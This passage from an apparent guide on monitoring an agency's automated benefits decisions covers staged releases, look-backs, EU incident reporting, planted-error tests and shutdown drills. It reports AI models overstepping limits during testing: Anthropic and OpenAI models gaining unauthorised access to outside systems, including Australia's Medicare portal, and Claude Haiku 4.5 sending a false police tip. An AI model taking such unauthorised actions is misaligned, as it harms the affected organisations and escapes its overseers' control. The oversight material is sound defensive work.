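A staged release gives a new version a small share of cases at first and increases the share only if the results look normal. This limits the damage from a fault, but less so if the agency relies on counting refusals to detect it. A version that decides a tenth of claims produces a tenth of the extra refusals that a full release would, and these take ten times as long to stand out from random variation. The fault therefore harms about the same number of people before the agency detects it.

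The advantage is much greater when caseworkers re-decide a fixed number of the new version's refusals each day. If they re-decided 20 a day, they would detect the faulty update after about 17 days, whatever share of claims it handled.

| Share of claims on the new version | Extra wrongful refusals a day | Days until the count of refusals shows the fault | People harmed by then | People harmed if re-decided cases show it after 17 days |
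|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 16 | 48 | 51 |
| 10% | 6 | 8 | 48 | 102 |
| 50% | 30 | 2 | 60 | 510 |
| 100% | 60 | 1 | 60 | 1,020 |

The count does best in this table because random variation is the only noise. When daily refusals vary more for other reasons, counting takes much longer. A staged release helps because both versions decide claims on the same day, so a holiday or a factory closure affects both and staff can compare their refusal rates directly.

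Using the new version for only 10% of claims in the first three weeks would give the re-decided cases time to arrive. The software should choose those claims at random, because a version that works well in one quiet district may fail elsewhere. Staged release suits improvements better than urgent corrections. If the current version is refusing people unlawfully, a three-week stage would leave nine-tenths of claimants subject to the same error during that time. The agency also needs a contract that stops its provider from updating the model for all claimants at once.

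### Finding the cause

If the faulty release contained 16 changes, engineers can remove half of them, run the same claims again and see whether the wrongful refusals disappear. By repeating this with whichever half contains the fault, they can find a single faulty change in four rounds. The method works less well when two changes cause errors only in combination.

Recreating a suspected cause can provide further evidence. Anthropic suspected that flawed training environments had contributed to its models' unauthorised actions during security tests. It trained a model on 80 such environments, and in simulations the model behaved far worse than it had before the training. The experiment shows that flawed environments can produce such behaviour, but not how much they contributed to the real incidents. Anthropic says they were not the only cause.

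The agency should also find out why its own checks missed the fault. If nobody was reading the alarms, correcting the payslip reader will not help the agency catch the next error.

### Searching past decisions

A look-back is a search of past decisions to find everyone a discovered fault affected. It should begin before the suspected start of the fault and continue backwards until the error rate looks normal, because the first wrong decision may have been made long before the first alarm.

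Suppose the faulty update ran for ten days and refused 4,600 people. Running their claims through the old version identifies the 600 it would have approved. Re-deciding these costs $36,000, compared with $276,000 for all 4,600. To check that the search was wide enough, caseworkers can re-decide a random 200 of the other 4,000. About 20 of these refusals should be wrong, since a tenth are wrong even in normal times. If 40 are wrong, the search has missed people.

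Anthropic carried out a much larger look-back in July 2026, reviewing more than 141,000 of its past security test runs. The review followed OpenAI's disclosure that its own models had reached systems at the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports that the review found Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, with the earliest incidents in April. Anthropic contacted two of the three, and neither had noticed the access.

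A sample would probably have missed these incidents. If each involved a single run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them. Anthropic says it had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact. Sampling is good for measuring common errors, but finding a few rare, serious ones requires searching every record. Even then, three is a minimum count, because a search can miss incidents that do not match the search criteria.

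Anthropic began its search because of a competitor's incident. The benefits agency could also start a search whenever another agency or its provider reports a fault, without waiting for its own alarm.

### Correcting decisions without waiting for applications

Once the look-back has produced a list, the agency should correct the decisions itself, without waiting for people to apply. On the earlier assumption that a tenth of wronged claimants complain, only 60 of the 600 would come forward.

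The agency should pay the missing money, cancel any debts and penalties that followed, and correct the record everywhere it sent the wrong decision. The housing office that denied a rent subsidy because the agency's record showed "claim refused" also has to reconsider its decision. The letter to the claimant should explain what went wrong, what the agency has done, and how to report losses the agency does not know about, such as a bank charge for a missed payment. Staff may need to phone people whose letters come back or who stopped using their online accounts.

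People whom the software overpaid need different treatment. They may have spent the money in good faith, and an automatic demand for repayment would put them in debt because of the agency's mistake. The agency should decide before launch how it will handle overpayments.

The benefits agency also has to decide when an incident is over. The European Commission's draft reporting form has a field for an end date, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that this could mean the day someone repaired the system or the day the harm ended. The agency should record both dates and keep the case open until it has paid every affected person it can find.

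### Two late notices

In 2026 two AI companies took months to tell public bodies what their models had done. Both cases involved AI agents acting on outside websites, rather than systems that decide claims, but they show how much an affected organisation can depend on the AI company to tell it what happened.

In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to public and non-public files on Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). The government did not hear from OpenAI until September, a delay of nearly three months (Fortune, *'Expressed my disappointment'*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken too long (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). Emails and texts also revealed delays in Canberra (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*,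 2026). An organisation should therefore identify in advance who can act on a notice, and make sure the notice reaches them.

On July 18, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the model was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The tip was marked as spam, which probably limited the harm. Anthropic notified the police 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

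A delay like this can include time before anyone noticed the fault and time before anyone told the people affected. Better monitoring shortens only the first, so the benefits agency's list of faults should also show when each affected person or organisation learned of the fault. The agency could give itself three working days from confirming a fault to warn other offices that rely on its decisions, even if it does not yet know the cause.

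### What EU law will require

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. The deadlines, set out on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Report immediately, and at the latest within |
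|---|---|
| Widespread infringement (a serious incident that also breaks EU law protecting people's interests across several member states), or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The first report may be incomplete. The provider then has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists software updates, changed settings and modified log files among the alterations to consider. The Act does not require the provider to wait for the authorities' permission, so this rule need not delay an urgent rollback any longer than it takes to notify them.

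Under the draft guidance, a deployer that identifies a serious incident should tell the provider within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the provider's duties pass to the deployer.

It is less clear which wrong decisions count as serious incidents. A breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights can be one, but the draft limits this to significant interference on a large scale. One of its examples is a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. Sixty wrongful refusals a day would probably qualify if they fell mainly on one ethnic group, but might not if they were spread evenly. The agency's lawyers should settle this in advance, because the 15-day limit for such a breach starts when the provider or deployer becomes aware of it.

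The duty does not apply yet. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, confirms that it starts with the Act's other high-risk duties, on December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits and on August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Act generally covers a high-risk system already in use on those dates only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design stays the same. A benefits agency that launched its software in 2026 might therefore have no duty to report under Article 73 for almost four years.

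Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate EU reporting duty. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Sidhu and colleagues explain that California gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

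Article 73's deadlines do little about slow detection, because a provider that takes 81 days to notice an incident and reports it the next day has still met the 15-day limit. Prompt detection has to come from the separate duty to monitor systems after release, and an organisation can only find out how well its monitoring works by testing it.

### Planting known errors

If no alarm goes off for a year, the agency cannot tell whether the software worked or the alarms failed. It can find out by planting errors whose correct answers it already knows, without harming any claimant.

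The monitoring unit can test the caseworkers who re-decide files by mixing in 50 invented claims, each wrongly refused. If the caseworkers catch 40 of the wrong refusals, the detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. The caseworkers should not know which files are invented, and the unit has to keep those files out of the payment system and the error statistics.

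To test the alarms, engineers copy last month's data, add 60 refusals a day from a date that only they know, and feed the copy to a duplicate of the monitoring software. They record how long the alarm takes to sound and how long someone takes to act on it. They should also test whether the monitoring detects a fault that leaves total refusals unchanged, a payslip reader that misreads one employer's forms, and a chatbot that gives last year's benefit rate.

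Suppose the agency plants 12 faults in a year to test its monitoring, which catches nine after an average of three days but misses the other three for the full 30 days of the test. Reporting an average delay of three days would leave out the worst failures. Counting each miss as 30 days raises the average to almost ten days, and even this is a minimum because the missed faults were still undetected when the test ended. If the monitoring had caught all 12, its true miss rate for such faults could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence.

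Planted errors also tend to be easier to find than real ones, because somebody had to think of them. The agency can make the test harder by copying faults that other organisations discovered late, and by asking caseworkers which mistakes they think nobody would notice. Some outside organisations test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic now asks them to check before each evaluation, under close supervision, that their closed test environments are in fact closed.

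### Rehearsing a shutdown

A stop button that nobody has pressed may not work, so the agency should test it, first on a copy of the system and then by switching a small share of real claims to the old version for an hour. The drill is most useful at an awkward time, such as a Friday afternoon when the head of monitoring is on holiday and the deputy has to decide.

Staff should measure the time from the deputy's order to the last automated refusal that reaches a claimant, which may arrive after the software stops. If 460 refusal letters are already waiting at the printer, they will go out unless someone stops them too. The drill should also show whether the agency can find the 58 caseworkers needed to decide that many cases by hand, and how many days claimants would wait if it could find only 30.

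The rehearsal can continue through the rest of the response. Staff use the test data to list the affected people, draft the letter, and call the contacts at the provider and the regulator to check that somebody answers. They then restart the system under the written conditions. Repeating the drill once or twice a year, and after any large change to the software or staff, shows whether the times are improving.

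### Estimating the errors nobody has found

The marked-fish method for estimating undiscovered faults also works for individual errors. Suppose that over the same three months audits find 40 wrong decisions, complaints reveal 30, and six appear on both lists. Complaints therefore caught six of the 40 errors that audits found, or 15%. If they caught 15% of all errors, the total is:

**40 × 30 ÷ 6 = 200**

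The agency has found 40 + 30 − 6 = 64 different errors, which leaves about 136 unseen. The estimate is rough because it depends on only six shared errors. With five shared errors the estimated total would be 240, and with seven it would be 171. A standard 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 115 to 330.

As with faults, the estimate is too low if both audits and complaints tend to find the obvious errors. Suppose there are really 400 errors, of which 100 are obvious and 300 subtle:

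| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Found by audits | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Found by complaints | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Expected on both lists | 6 | 0.3 | about 6 |
| Estimated total | 100 | Cannot be estimated without overlap | about 200 |

The agency would see the same 40, 30 and six and conclude that there were 200 errors when there were 400. Because nearly all the overlap comes from the obvious errors, both lists look more complete than they are. Estimating each kind separately gives the right answer for the obvious errors, but the agency will probably have no shared cases from which to estimate the subtle ones.

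The bias disappears if the audit picks decisions at random and reviewers catch subtle errors as reliably as obvious ones, even if complaints reveal mostly obvious errors. Planting errors of both kinds can test whether reviewers catch them equally well. The estimate can also be too high. If audits looked mainly at payments while complaints came mainly from people who were refused, few errors could appear on both lists, however complete each list was. Staff also have to match the lists by decision number, because failing to recognise that the same error is on both lists raises the estimate.

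### Questions an auditor can ask

An auditor should ask for records made at the time and test a few of them, because a written policy shows only what the agency intended to do.

| Question | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|
| What share of decisions is wrong, and how precise is the figure? | The latest blind random sample with its margin of error, and 20 of its files for the auditor to have re-decided |
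| Who found the last five faults, and how long had they lasted? | The fault list, checked against the dates of the first complaints |
| Which alarms did staff dismiss? | The written reasons, and a fresh look at ten of the cases |
| Who can stop the system tonight? | The signed role description, and an unannounced call to the deputy |
| How long does a stop take? | Time-stamped records of the last drill, including the last letter sent |
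| How many people did the last update reach before anyone checked its decisions? | The release log and the version number on each decision |
| Which planted errors did the monitoring miss? | The full list of planted errors, which the auditor gets from whoever planted them |
| Did everyone harmed by the last fault get their money? | The look-back list, matched against bank payments |
| When did affected people and other offices hear about it? | Copies of the notices, compared with the date staff confirmed the fault |
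| Which errors could none of these checks find? | A written list of known gaps, such as abandoned claims, with a plan and a date for each |
| What changed because of the monitoring? | Rollbacks, corrected rules and repaired data feeds that followed a finding |
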